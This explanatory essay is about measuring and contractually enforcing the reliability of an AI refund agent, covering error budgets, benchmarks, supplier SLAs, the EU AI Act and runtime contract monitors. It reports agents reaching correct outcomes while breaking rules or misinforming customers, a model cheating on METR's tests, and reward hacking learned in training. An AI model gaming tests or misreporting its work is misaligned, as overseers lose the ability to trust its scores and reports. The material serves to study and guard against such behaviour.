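They also need to record how many requests the agent handled. Twelve wrongful refunds in 200,000 requests are within the limit, but twelve in 20,000 are six times the permitted rate. Pan and colleagues complain that reports of AI incidents often omit this total, so nobody can calculate an incident rate. They add that evidence about reliability applies only to the configuration that produced it, so the count has to start again with each new model.

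Pan and colleagues define correctness more strictly than Song does. They count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. Suppose the agent refunds a broken lamp because it has invented a product recall, when the policy allowed the refund anyway. The customer loses nothing, but the same invention could lead to a wrongful refund the next day.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. The shop could reasonably investigate bad reasoning as a warning, but count only bad decisions against the error budget.

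### Reliability is different from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and define measures for each that don't depend on the agent's overall success rate. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose noticeably while overall reliability improved only a little.

An agent can score high on their measure of consistency even if it fails most tasks. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks.

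Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. Agent A receives ten equally common kinds of request and always gets eight right and two wrong, so its consistency is 1. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every request, so its consistency is 0.36. The shop can send the two kinds that Agent A gets wrong to staff and let the agent handle the rest, but it can't do this with Agent B because every request is equally likely to fail.

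Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. To alter the conditions, they make tools fail, reorder the fields in a database, or reword a request from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Predictability measures whether the agent's confidence matches its results. When it reports being 80% sure, it should be right 80% of the time. A refund agent that met this standard could hand over the requests it was likely to get wrong.

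The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of the overall average, because averaging would make an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time look acceptable. But the safety score alone can also hide this harm. If every violation has the maximum severity of 1, that agent still scores 0.99. At a refund desk that handles 200,000 requests a year, it would commit 2,000 severe violations, so the owner needs to see the number of violations as well as the score.

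### Succeeding every time or succeeding once

The measure pass^k, which requires success in all k trials of a test case, comes from the benchmark τ-bench. The similar-looking *pass@k* counts a case if the agent succeeds in at least one of them. If each trial is independent and succeeds with probability p, then pass^k is pᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For an agent with a 95% chance of success:

| Trials | pass^k | pass@k |
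|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | More than 99.99% |
| 10 | 60% | More than 99.99% |

As the number of trials k grows, the agent's pass^k score falls and its pass@k score rises. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep the one that works. The refund desk gets one attempt per customer and pays out at the end of it, so pass^k is the better guide there.

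Some cases are harder than others for real agents. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's retail tasks. It succeeded in 79% of single trials, and solved 58% of the tasks all four times (pass^4) and 92% at least once (pass@4). If every trial had had the same 79% chance of success, pass^4 would have been 39% and pass@4 almost 100%. GPT-5 failed 8% of the tasks every time and had mixed results on 34%, which a single test run would misjudge.

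Song uses pass^k to decide whether a new version of an agent may go into service. Every test case runs three to five times. For rules about safety, authority and when to hold back, the agent must succeed in every trial of every case. For ordinary quality, the contract sets a lower threshold, such as 95%. A few hundred cases are too few to confirm the limit of 1 in 10,000, but they can reveal a clearly worse version.

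### A better average with three data leaks

Song illustrates the gate with the hypothetical product-review agent, using invented figures. Engineers run each version five times on each of 200 cases. The version in service has a pass^5 of 91.0%. It sends too many angry but harmless reviews to staff, so an engineer edits the prompt.

The edited version scores 93.5%. It makes needless hand-overs in only 3 of 20 cases, down from 10. But in another 3 cases it publishes reviews that contain personal data, such as a customer's email address, which the contract forbids. The average improves because it gives a leaked address the same weight as a needless hand-over. (The counts for the individual groups actually add up to 191 out of 200, or 95.5%, so the average should look even better than Song states.)

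Song's gate blocks this version because any leak counts as a failure. The engineers then add a sentence to the prompt saying that the rule on personal data takes priority over the tone of the review. The new version hands over 2 cases needlessly and leaks nothing, so it can go on to the final tests.

If the owner wants no leaks, the rule against them has to stay outside the average. Giving each leak ten times the weight of a hand-over would rule out the edited version in this example, but a large enough drop in hand-overs would still outweigh the leaks.

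### How outcome scores hide broken rules

The gate worked because the tests checked for personal data. Many benchmarks check only the final result of a task. For example, τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, has agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. It awards full marks if the final database and the agent's messages to the customer match an answer key.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, checked whether agents with full marks had also followed their instructions. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the instructions and evaluate recorded traces against them. They applied it to 424 traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude traces with full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule.

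In one of them, a customer called Sophia suspected she had booked several flights for the same day. The agent found the clashes and cancelled the two reservations she chose. The plan AgentPex had worked out for the task required the agent to check the database again to confirm the cancellations, but it never did. They had gone through this time, so the agent got full marks.

The 83% figure needs careful reading because 449 of the 723 violations in all the Claude traces were of a single rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. The rule could matter at a refund desk, where an agent might announce a refund in the same message that requests it, and the payment could then fail. Most owners would still worry more about o4-mini, which never broke that rule but skipped a required identity check seven times.

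Sharma and colleagues had people check 13 of the reported violations and found no false alarms. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and came entirely from the phone company, and the language model judged each trace only once. The three tested models are also old by 2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, used ordinary software instead of a language model to check 37 rules on the same benchmark. They call their system ContrAgent. Their *joint^4* score counts a task only if the agent reaches the right outcome and breaks none of the rules in all four trials. The results for Claude 3.7 show how much the choice of rules matters:

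| Domain | Right outcome in all four trials | Also no rule broken | The same, without the rule on text and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Phone company | 25% | 0% | 19% |

Claude 3.7 broke the rule on text and tool calls in nearly every successful trace, which reduced its joint score to zero in every domain. Without that rule, its joint score for the shop is almost the same as its outcome score, but its joint score is still 10 points lower than its outcome score for the airline and about 6 points lower for the phone company. These gaps are better estimates of how often it reached a good outcome while breaking some other rule.

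Other models' scores also fell, GPT-4.1's from 40% to 28% on the airline tasks and o4-mini's from 26% to 12% on the phone company tasks. In 46% of its successful traces on those phone company tasks, o4-mini acted before looking up how much data the customer had used.

Cao and colleagues call a run a *corrupt success* if it reaches the right end state by breaking a rule or misinforming the customer. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the older τ-bench. A success had to pass six further checks, including whether the agent described the policy correctly, reported prices as they appeared in the records, and did what it claimed to have done.

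Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5's pass^4 for the shop dropped from 58% to 24%, the highest of any model under these conditions. The checks also changed the ranking. Mistral had succeeded more often than Kimi in the shop, 68% to 61%, but with the checks Kimi led 27% to 16%.

Some of the failures would be serious at a refund desk. Mistral made arithmetic mistakes in refund calculations and invented flight details. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry it out but never did.

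GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own, which could have biased the comparison. Cao and colleagues therefore reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This shows that most of the reported violations were real, but it doesn't measure how many the judge missed. They also concede that their checks treat every violation as equally bad.

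An owner who wants to use such a score has to decide which rules it should cover. If the gate rejects any version that breaks any rule, a formatting rule like the one on text and tool calls could keep a good agent out of service. Sharma and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent does a simple sum itself, though its instructions require a calculator, the owner may not care as long as the sum is right. They propose marking which instructions are mandatory and which are advice, and warn that developers who receive an alert for every small deviation will stop paying attention.

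### When a measure becomes a target

Adding indicators creates a problem, because people and machines adapt to whatever the owner measures. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships in monetary policy that had looked dependable broke down when the authorities tried to use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

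The hand-over rate at the refund desk is an example. If nobody is trying to lower it, a low rate suggests that the agent can decide most requests. If the owner tells the engineers to halve it, the easiest way is to make the agent guess on requests it would otherwise have handed over. The rate falls, but it no longer indicates how many requests the agent can decide.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained a related problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. For instance, if schools pay teachers by test scores, teachers may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. The best bonus is therefore smaller than if the measured task were the only one, and sometimes the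 employer should pay only a fixed wage.

The model applies to the people who build and adjust a refund agent, but not directly to the agent, which earns no bonus. A supplier that earns a fee for every request the agent closes has a reason to make it close requests that it should hand over. The engineer in Song's example had a similar incentive, since the task was to reduce hand-overs and doing so improved the average.

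Training can put the same pressure on the model, because it strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. A model may then learn to exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, encountered this problem when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated.

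The longest estimate, which counts cheating as success, is more than twenty times the shortest, which counts it as failure. METR did not consider the figures robust.

The shop could have this problem on a small scale if its engineers forgot to hide a field in the test database that contains the correct decision for each request. An agent that finds the field will get a perfect score, then perform worse on real customers, whose records have no such field. Before testing starts, the specification should define a run as a failure if the agent used information it wouldn't have in service.

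### Making the measures harder to game

One way to counter Goodhart's law is to pair indicators so that gaming one makes another worse. If a system abstains needlessly to stay within the limit on prohibited actions, those abstentions count against Song's limit on avoidable abstentions, which also takes human reviewers' capacity into account. If the shop allowed 10,000 needless hand-overs a year, its staff would face about 40 every working day, which may be reason enough to set a lower limit.

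Paired indicators protect only against tricks that somebody has thought of. An agent could keep both wrongful refunds and hand-overs low while misinforming customers about the policy, as some of the agents in Cao and colleagues' tests did. The owner would need to read a sample of conversations to discover this, and then add an indicator for false statements about the policy.

Keeping some tests hidden makes it harder to tune an agent to them. Song reserves some expert-checked cases for the final decision on a release and restricts access to them. If an engineer opens one to investigate a failure, it moves to the ordinary tests and a new case takes its place. Cases from real incidents stay in the tests unless the contract changes.

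Even a hidden test becomes less reliable with reuse. If the shop tries 30 versions of a prompt on the same hidden cases and keeps the one with the best score, it has partly chosen the luckiest version. Hiding the cases also doesn't help if the agent can exploit the software that runs the test, because the exploit works on unseen cases too.

The remaining reply is to set rules that no gain in quality can offset. In Song's method, a program that automatically improves prompts may keep a new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on every group of scenarios, does better on at least one, and produces no prohibited actions. This prevents the trade in the product-review example, where fewer hand-overs seemed to make up for three leaks.

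Such a rule needs a very reliable check. Suppose a language model checks whether the refund agent broke a prohibition, and wrongly reports a violation in one out of every 100 clean runs. With 200 test cases and five trials each, it would raise about ten false alarms for a flawless agent. The gate would almost certainly block that agent, and engineers would soon learn to overrule the gate.

Song therefore requires ordinary code to check every rule about safety and authority, and lets language models grade matters such as whether an explanation is faithful to the evidence. Code can easily compare the account that receives a refund with the one that paid, but it can't reliably tell whether the agent misdescribed the returns policy in a long conversation. The owner may want to forbid such misdescriptions too, but in practice will have to set a budget for them and accept that the count is an estimate.

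## What suppliers promise and what the law requires

The refund agent's error budget commits only the shop. The shop rents the model behind the agent, and under suppliers' standard terms, the supplier wouldn't pay for any of the damage if the model started misreading the returns policy. Suppliers promise that the model will respond, and sometimes how fast, but leave the customer to deal with what the response contains.

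### What the standard agreements cover

Three large cloud companies publish detailed agreements for the models they rent out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers the service Amazon's cloud division uses to offer models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* (June 2026 version) covers Google's Gemini models. Microsoft (2025) includes the models on its Azure AI Foundry platform in a long agreement for all its online services. Speeds are in tokens, the pieces of words a model produces one at a time.

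| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly availability | 99.9% | 99.5%, or 95% for some models | 99.9% |
| What counts against it | Requests that return a 500 error code | Periods of five minutes or more in which over 5% of requests return a server error | Requests that return an error code |
| Speed | No promise | For three Gemini 2.5 models on reserved capacity, a median of 60 to 110 tokens per second in 99% of five-minute intervals | For some models on reserved capacity, an average above a set target in 99% of minutes |
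| Correct or safe answers | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Some exclusions | Repeated model crashes, the customer's own equipment | Requests that use Google Search, errors caused by quotas | Faulty input or instructions, preview versions |
| Remedy for low availability | Credit of 10%, 25% or 100% of the month's charges | Credit of 10%, 25% or 50% | Credit of 10% or 25% |

In all three agreements the credit is the only remedy, and the customer has to claim it with evidence of the failure.

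The definitions favour the supplier. If 4% of the refund agent's calls to a Gemini model failed all month, Google would record no downtime, although about 670 customers would have been affected, assuming one call per request. AWS counts any five-minute interval in which a customer sends no requests as fully available, and Microsoft does much the same for each minute. An agent that stops calling a broken service would therefore reduce the shop's claim.

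A wrongful refund doesn't appear in these figures, because the model returned its answer without an error code. Suppose the shop pays $1,000 a month for its model. Microsoft would credit it $250 if availability fell to 98%, but nothing if the model was always available and the agent wrongly paid out $4,000.

The companies that develop models promise little more. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for every model in a service that costs extra. It lists speed commitments for GPT-5.6 and older models, such as 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none for the GPT-6 models. OpenAI says some enterprise contracts may give credits for missed speed targets. Anthropic "targets" 99.5% uptime in its Priority Tier, which it no longer sells and which excludes its newest models. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for judging whether the output suits the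 use, including whether a person should review it.

Availability still matters. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of Anthropic's Claude service at about 99.05% over 90 days, which means about 20 hours of disruption. At 200,000 requests a year, the shop would have received about 460 refund requests during those hours. If the agent fails closed, those customers wait and the shop loses no money.

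Suppliers can also change their promises faster than a shop can renegotiate. Six weeks after the 19 May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, a new version added an exception that lowers the promised availability of some models to 95%. This raises the permitted downtime for those models from 3.6 hours to 36 over a 30-day month. Microsoft, by contrast, promises not to change its terms during a subscription's initial period.

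### A spam filter with a limit of 1 in 10,000

Microsoft does promise good decisions in one part of its agreement, which covers the spam filter in its business email service. If the filter wrongly treats more than 1 in 250,000 emails as spam, the customer can claim a credit of 25% of the month's fee. The credit rises to 50% above 1 in 10,000, which is also the refund agent's limit, and to 100% above 1 in 100.

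The exclusions make this promise much easier to keep. Microsoft doesn't count emails in the junk folder, where the recipient can still find them, or emails written mostly in other languages than English. The customer has to report each mistake and include the complete original message. Under the terms, the customer also acknowledges that classifying these mistakes is subjective and that Microsoft will make a "good faith estimation" of the rate from the evidence the customer supplies.

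Even so, the spam filter shows that a supplier can promise a numerical limit on a statistical system's mistakes. Microsoft runs the whole filter, gives it the same task for every customer, and handles enough email to measure very low error rates. A company that rents out a general model for the shop's refund desk has none of these advantages. It doesn't know the shop's returns policy, and it can't tell whether the shop's payment records were out of date. The shop would be more likely to get such a promise from a company that sells a complete refund agent and controls its prompts, tools and tests.

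### AgentSLA: a language for agreements about agents

*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a way to write such promises so that software can read them. It builds on ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine characteristics, such as reliability and security. It adds sustainability, autonomy (how often the agent needs help from its user) and properties of the output, such as conciseness and consistency. It also extends existing characteristics to cover fairness and the accuracy of results.

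An agreement in their language consists of guarantee terms. Each term names the agent it covers (its scope), states any conditions under which the promise applies, and sets one or more objectives. An objective compares a metric with a threshold. In their example, the agent's average time to start answering, over the last ten messages, must be under one second.

For the refund agent, the closest metric in their list is precision, here the share of payments that were correct. If the agent pays 190,000 of the 200,000 requests, 20 wrongful payments leave it with a precision of just under 99.99%. A clause could look like this:

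| Element | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | The refund agent, with a reference to the description of its model |
| Qualifying condition | Payment records are at most 15 minutes old |
| Metric | Precision, averaged over a year |
| Objective | More than 99.989% |
| Provider of the measurement | The shop's auditors |

The shop might have trouble writing the second line. Users can't add their own metrics, and the existing ones mostly describe the model and its output, so there is probably no metric for the age of a payment record. The shop also needs another clause to cover wrongful refusals, which don't affect precision.

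The language usefully covers *drift*, a change in behaviour over time, with a metric that subtracts the average in one period from the average in the next. However, wrongful refunds should be so rare that a rise from one in March to three in April could easily be chance. Each metric has a field for uncertainty, but Jouneaux and Cabot set it to zero in their example, so the shop and its supplier would have to agree on a realistic value.

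So far there is little evidence that the language works in practice. Jouneaux and Cabot discussed their quality characteristics with partners in a research project and built a program that checks whether an agreement is well formed, for instance whether its units and operators are valid. They have not yet tested the language on industrial projects or generated the monitors that would measure an agent's performance. Agents today will ignore such an agreement because the common protocol for communication between them does not support it.

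Some of the listed qualities, including creativity, have no precise metric. More importantly for the shop, a guarantee term contains no remedy and no instructions for the agent if it misses the objective. The parties would have to write both elsewhere.

### Terms a buyer can negotiate

Companies have long paid others to run their payrolls and call centres, under outsourcing contracts that give the customer the right to inspect the work and to take it over when the supplier fails. A shop with enough bargaining power could ask for similar rights over an AI agent.

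An *audit log* clause would require the supplier to keep a trace of each refund and give the shop access to it. The clause should set how long the supplier keeps the traces, because a bank dispute can arise weeks after the payment. It should also require each trace to include the model version, the prompt and the records the agent saw. Without those, the shop could show that a refund was wrongful but not whether the agent or an outdated record caused it.

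A *drift duty* would require the supplier to watch for changes in the agent's behaviour and tell the shop before changing the model. The shop could insist on running its own test cases first and on keeping the old version until the new one passes. Some suppliers already sell part of this. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* lets large customers buy access to a specific model snapshot for at least 30 days. That gives the shop some control over when the model changes, but no guarantee of the next one's quality.

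*Step-in rights* would let the shop take over the refund desk, or bring in another company, if the agent repeatedly missed its limit. To use them, the shop needs immediate access to the open requests, the payment system and the traces, as well as staff who can still decide refunds.

These terms cost money, and a small shop on standard terms won't get most of them. It can still keep its own traces, run its own tests before switching models, and make sure its staff control the payment account.

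### PACT: putting money behind a task contract

An audit log can show that an agent failed, but it doesn't settle who pays for the failure. In *PACT*, Sharma (2026) proposes a contract format for two agents, or the companies behind them, to agree in advance on who will pay and how much. *PACT* is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Sharma, its sole author, works independently and labels it experimental. The draft expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

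A PACT contract identifies the task, the deadline, the price and the test that the work must pass. It must also include the liability terms, and both parties sign the whole document. In Sharma's example, a buyer pays $180 in a digital currency for a piece of work. By default, the contract runs as follows:

1. The buyer deposits the $180 with a *facilitator*, which holds the money in escrow.
2. The seller deposits an $18 bond, and a further 50 cents to pay for checking the work.
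3. The seller delivers the work with the evidence that the contract requires.
4. An independent verifier applies the agreed test.
5. If the work passes, the facilitator pays the seller. It returns the bond after a further hour in which anyone can submit proof of fraud, provided that any subcontracts are also complete.
6. If the work fails, the facilitator applies the remedy in the contract, up to a cap of $180.

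The facilitator only checks that the documents have the required form and applies the rules. It may not judge the quality of the work. If the seller delivers no valid evidence, the facilitator must treat the work as failed, so a seller gains nothing by withholding evidence.

Some of the rules fix mistakes in Sharma's first version. That version identified the test only by its web address, so a buyer could swap in a harder test after signing and claim that the seller had failed. The new version requires a *hash*, a short code computed from the test's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The first version could also lock up the money forever if the seller never delivered, and a defrauded buyer recovered nothing from the bond.

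Another rule requires a test that a seller can't pass by doing almost nothing. If a contract asked only that 99% of the returned rows be correct, a seller could comply by returning one correct row out of millions. Similarly, a refund agent tested only on avoiding wrong payments could pass by paying nobody.

PACT suits a task with a clear end, such as converting a file, better than it suits a refund desk. The desk makes 200,000 small decisions a year, and staff may discover a wrongful refund weeks later. The parties could allow much more time for challenges than the example's one hour, but the seller's bond would be tied up throughout. Someone would also have to pay for checking. At 50 cents each, checking every refund would cost $100,000 a year, to prevent losses that the owner has already limited to $4,000.

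Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works between independent companies. Sharma will consider the experiment a success if two separately built facilitators can settle contracts between different buyers' and sellers' software, with records that each can check. Even then, PACT as drafted would create no new right to sue, and would leave any damage above the cap to whatever other remedies the parties have.

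### What the EU AI Act requires

A supplier must obey the law even if it refuses a customer's terms. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An online shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk, but the agent's owner can still use the Act as a list of things to ask the supplier for.

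Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout its life. The Act sets no figure, but the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. A declared figure is closer to a service-level indicator than to a service-level agreement, because it describes the expected performance without fixing compensation. However, a buyer can copy the figure into a contract and attach a remedy.

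Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans but does not require them. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include such plans, or through another method.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people who supervise the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define that state, so the specification has to define it. For a system that assesses loans, it could mean leaving applications undecided or passing them to staff, and the choice matters to an applicant who needs an answer by Friday.

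These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Public bodies in the EU can already write similar duties into their purchase contracts. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and follows the Act's requirements closely. A lighter version is for other systems, and a private company could borrow from it for a refund agent. The clauses are voluntary and form an annex to a main contract. They leave payment and liability to that contract, so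 a buyer still has to negotiate what happens when the agent fails.

### Who compensates the customer?

All of these agreements are between a supplier and a buyer, so the customer whose lamp arrived broken is not a party to any of them. If the agent wrongly refuses her $80, a credit on the shop's next bill doesn't help her, and Microsoft's terms explicitly exclude losses suffered by end-users. Credits also do little to deter a supplier from harming people outside the contract, because a credit's size depends on the buyer's bill, not the harm.

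Liability law can reach further. The shop owes its customer a refund whatever software it uses, and she can sue if it doesn't pay. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said.

This gives the shop a strong reason to control its agent but gives the supplier a weaker one. If the shop tries to recover the money from the supplier, its contract may limit it to a credit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let people claim directly from the makers of defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, without having to prove negligence. It covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses such as a refused refund. It would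 therefore do more for a patient harmed by a faulty infusion pump than for the customer with the lamp.

Most people won't sue over $80. If the agent wrongly refuses a thousand customers and ten of them complain, the shop keeps nearly all the money. A regulator or a consumer organisation might act for the whole group, but only if someone notices the pattern. The shop's own count of wrongful refusals can reveal that pattern, so it helps protect customers who would never sue.

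Insurance provides money for large claims that a company can't pay itself. An insurer can also require safeguards, such as a limit on payments, before it offers cover. Insurance is poor value for the refund agent's ordinary errors, because the owner can set aside $4,000 a year for them. It makes more sense for a rare disaster, such as a leak of every customer's payment records.

To price that cover, an insurer has to estimate how often such disasters happen. Pan and colleagues complain that AI incident reports often leave out how many times the system was used, and this omission is a serious obstacle to calculating a rate. An insurer that can't calculate one will charge a high premium to be safe, cap what it pays or refuse the business. A shop that has kept its traces and counted its requests can at least offer the insurer its own record.

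## Writing terms that a machine can check

To prevent a wrong refund, software has to compare each payment with the specification before the money leaves. A careful record of past refunds can't do this, though it may persuade an insurer. "Refund only approved requests" is too vague for software to check because it doesn't specify what counts as an approval or whether approval can come after the payment.

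### When a system satisfies a contract

Engineers who design vehicles and other machines with built-in software write an *assume-guarantee contract* as a triple (V, A, G). V is a list of observable variables, such as the age of the payment records and the amount of each refund. The assumption, A, is the set of behaviours that the system may expect of its surroundings, and the guarantee, G, is the set that the system promises. Each behaviour is one complete history of the variables, such as everything that happens between a customer's login and the end of the session.

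A system satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours either violates A or meets G. If M is the set of the system's behaviours and Ā is everything outside A, the condition is M ⊆ G ∪ Ā. Suppose the refund agent's contract assumes that the payment records are at most 15 minutes old, and guarantees that the agent pays only what they support:

| Are the records fresh? | Does the agent pay only what they support? | Verdict |
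|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| Yes | No | Violated |
| No | Yes | Satisfied |
| No | No | Satisfied |

The last row leaves the same gap as Meyer's preconditions, because when the records are stale, the agent can pay anybody any amount and still satisfy the contract. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' contract-checking software, avoids this by rejecting any action that permanently violates either the assumption or the guarantee, and it reports which one failed. The shop could also write a separate contract with no assumption, which guarantees that the agent pays nothing if the records are older than 15 minutes.

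The definition allows no error budget. If the agent could make one forbidden payment in 200,000 sessions, it doesn't satisfy the contract, however well it performs on average. A language model alone will probably never meet this standard, but a model combined with software that blocks forbidden payments can. This kind of contract is therefore better suited to prohibited actions than to judgements about scratched lamps.

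Before using a contract, its owner can check that it is consistent and compatible. A contract is *consistent* if some system could satisfy it. For example, a contract with no assumptions that requires a refund in every session and also forbids all refunds is inconsistent. A contract is *compatible* if some environment could meet its assumption. One that assumes the customer is both logged in and anonymous is incompatible. Every system satisfies an incompatible contract, because the assumption never holds and so nothing the agent does can count as a violation. A mistake in the assumption could therefore disable a rule without anyone noticing.

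### Rules about order and time

Many refund rules concern the order of events, so software can't check them by looking at one payment at a time. *Linear temporal logic*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, can express such rules. It adds the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". The original logic describes runs, or traces, that go on forever, but a later version covers finite traces, which suits an agent whose sessions end.

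The rule "no refund before approval" becomes:

*(no refund until approval) or (always no refund)*

The rule needs its second half because "p until q" is true only if q eventually happens. Without the second half, a session in which the agent rightly refuses a refund would break the rule, because no approval ever came. Song avoids this kind of mistake by counting justified refusals to act and hand-overs to staff as acceptable outcomes under a contract.

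The rule "every refund is followed by a confirmation" becomes:

*always (if refund, then eventually confirmation)*

Suppose the agent looks up an order, tries to pay without approval, and ends the session without confirming anything. If nothing intervened, the two rules would fare as follows:

| Moment | No refund before approval | Every refund is followed by a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | Not violated | Not violated |
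| The agent tries to pay | Violated for good | Waiting for a confirmation |
| The session ends | Violated | Violated |

If the agent tries to pay a refund without approval, a monitor can block the payment immediately, because an approval given later would not satisfy the rule that approval comes first. The confirmation rule can still be met ten messages after the refund, so the monitor can't detect a violation until the session ends, when it is too late to block anything.

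Computer scientists call a rule a *safety property* if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterward can undo it, and a *liveness property* if it requires something to happen eventually. ("Safety" here does not refer to how much harm a violation does.) An owner who wants to enforce a liveness rule during the session has to give it a deadline. For example, the shop could require the agent to send the confirmation as its next action after a refund, so that the monitor can reject any other action. The agent could still stop after the refund without sending the confirmation, but the email is simple enough that the payment software could send it without the agent.

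The shop also has to define when a session ends. If a customer closes the browser halfway through and the session stays open for a week, a missing confirmation will stay "pending" for a week too.

Xiao and colleagues show the value of such rules with four short examples. The first rule requires a policy check before a refund, and the second allows at most two transfers. The third forbids changes to a file after a money-laundering check, and the fourth requires a fresh confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted text. For each rule, they wrote a trace in which every call is acceptable by itself and only the order or number of calls is wrong. ContrAgent caught all four violations, which a filter that checks each call separately could not detect.

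### How ContrAgent checks a refund

ContrAgent builds its contracts from a fixed vocabulary of *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests on the agent's tool calls and their results. One predicate tests whether the agent has called the refund tool. Others compare the refund amount with a limit, check the account against one on file, or count earlier calls. Ordinary code evaluates each predicate. The vocabulary separates predicates about the agent's choices, such as the amount, from predicates about its surroundings, such as the result of a database query or the customer's permissions. An assumption may use only predicates about the surroundings.

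An engineer can write the formulas by hand, or have a language model draft them from the shop's policy. The model produces a formula with placeholders, which ordinary code replaces with predicates. The system then translates the formula back into English so a person can check it.

Next comes compilation. Each formula corresponds to a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and exactly one next state for every event. The automaton for "no refund before approval" needs three states:

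| Current state | If an approval arrives | If the agent tries to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (the start) | Approved | Violated |
| Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated |

Counters outside the automaton track quantities such as the number of calls, so the automaton doesn't need a separate state for every possible number. ContrAgent keeps a simplified version of the formula and updates it after each event instead of building the whole automaton, so checks don't get slower as the session gets longer. However, it may detect an unavoidable violation a little later than a complete automaton would.

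Before the contracts go into service, ContrAgent tests whether all of them can apply and hold together. If they can't, it looks for the smallest groups that conflict, such as one contract that allows at most 5 calls to a tool and another that requires more than 7. The test can miss some conflicts. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation immediately after each refund, and another requires a log entry immediately after each refund. The agent can't do both at once, but it can satisfy both rules by never issuing a refund, so the test finds no conflict. The shop could catch this by adding a temporary contract that requires at least one refund and running the test again.

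Once the agent is in service, each proposed tool call goes through these steps:

1. ContrAgent intercepts the call before the tool executes it.
2. It evaluates the predicates and counters as if the call had gone ahead.
3. It updates every contract and looks for a permanent violation.
4. If there is none, the tool executes the call. ContrAgent checks the result before the agent sees it.
5. If there is a violation, ContrAgent removes the call from the monitored trace and follows the strategy in the violated contract. It can block the call, redirect it to a safe alternative, or escalate it to a person. Blocking is the default.
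6. The model receives a message that names the contract, explains the rejection and may suggest what to do next, such as checking the policy first.

In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the contract has no assumption. Its guarantee requires an approval, forbids any refund before it, and limits a refund to $42. After an approval arrives, the agent proposes a $50 refund. The predicate for calling the refund tool is true, but the predicate "amount at most $42" is false. No later event can make a $50 refund smaller, so the contract fails permanently and the monitor stops the call before any money moves. A contract with a different strategy could send the request to a member of staff, who might have the authority to pay $50.

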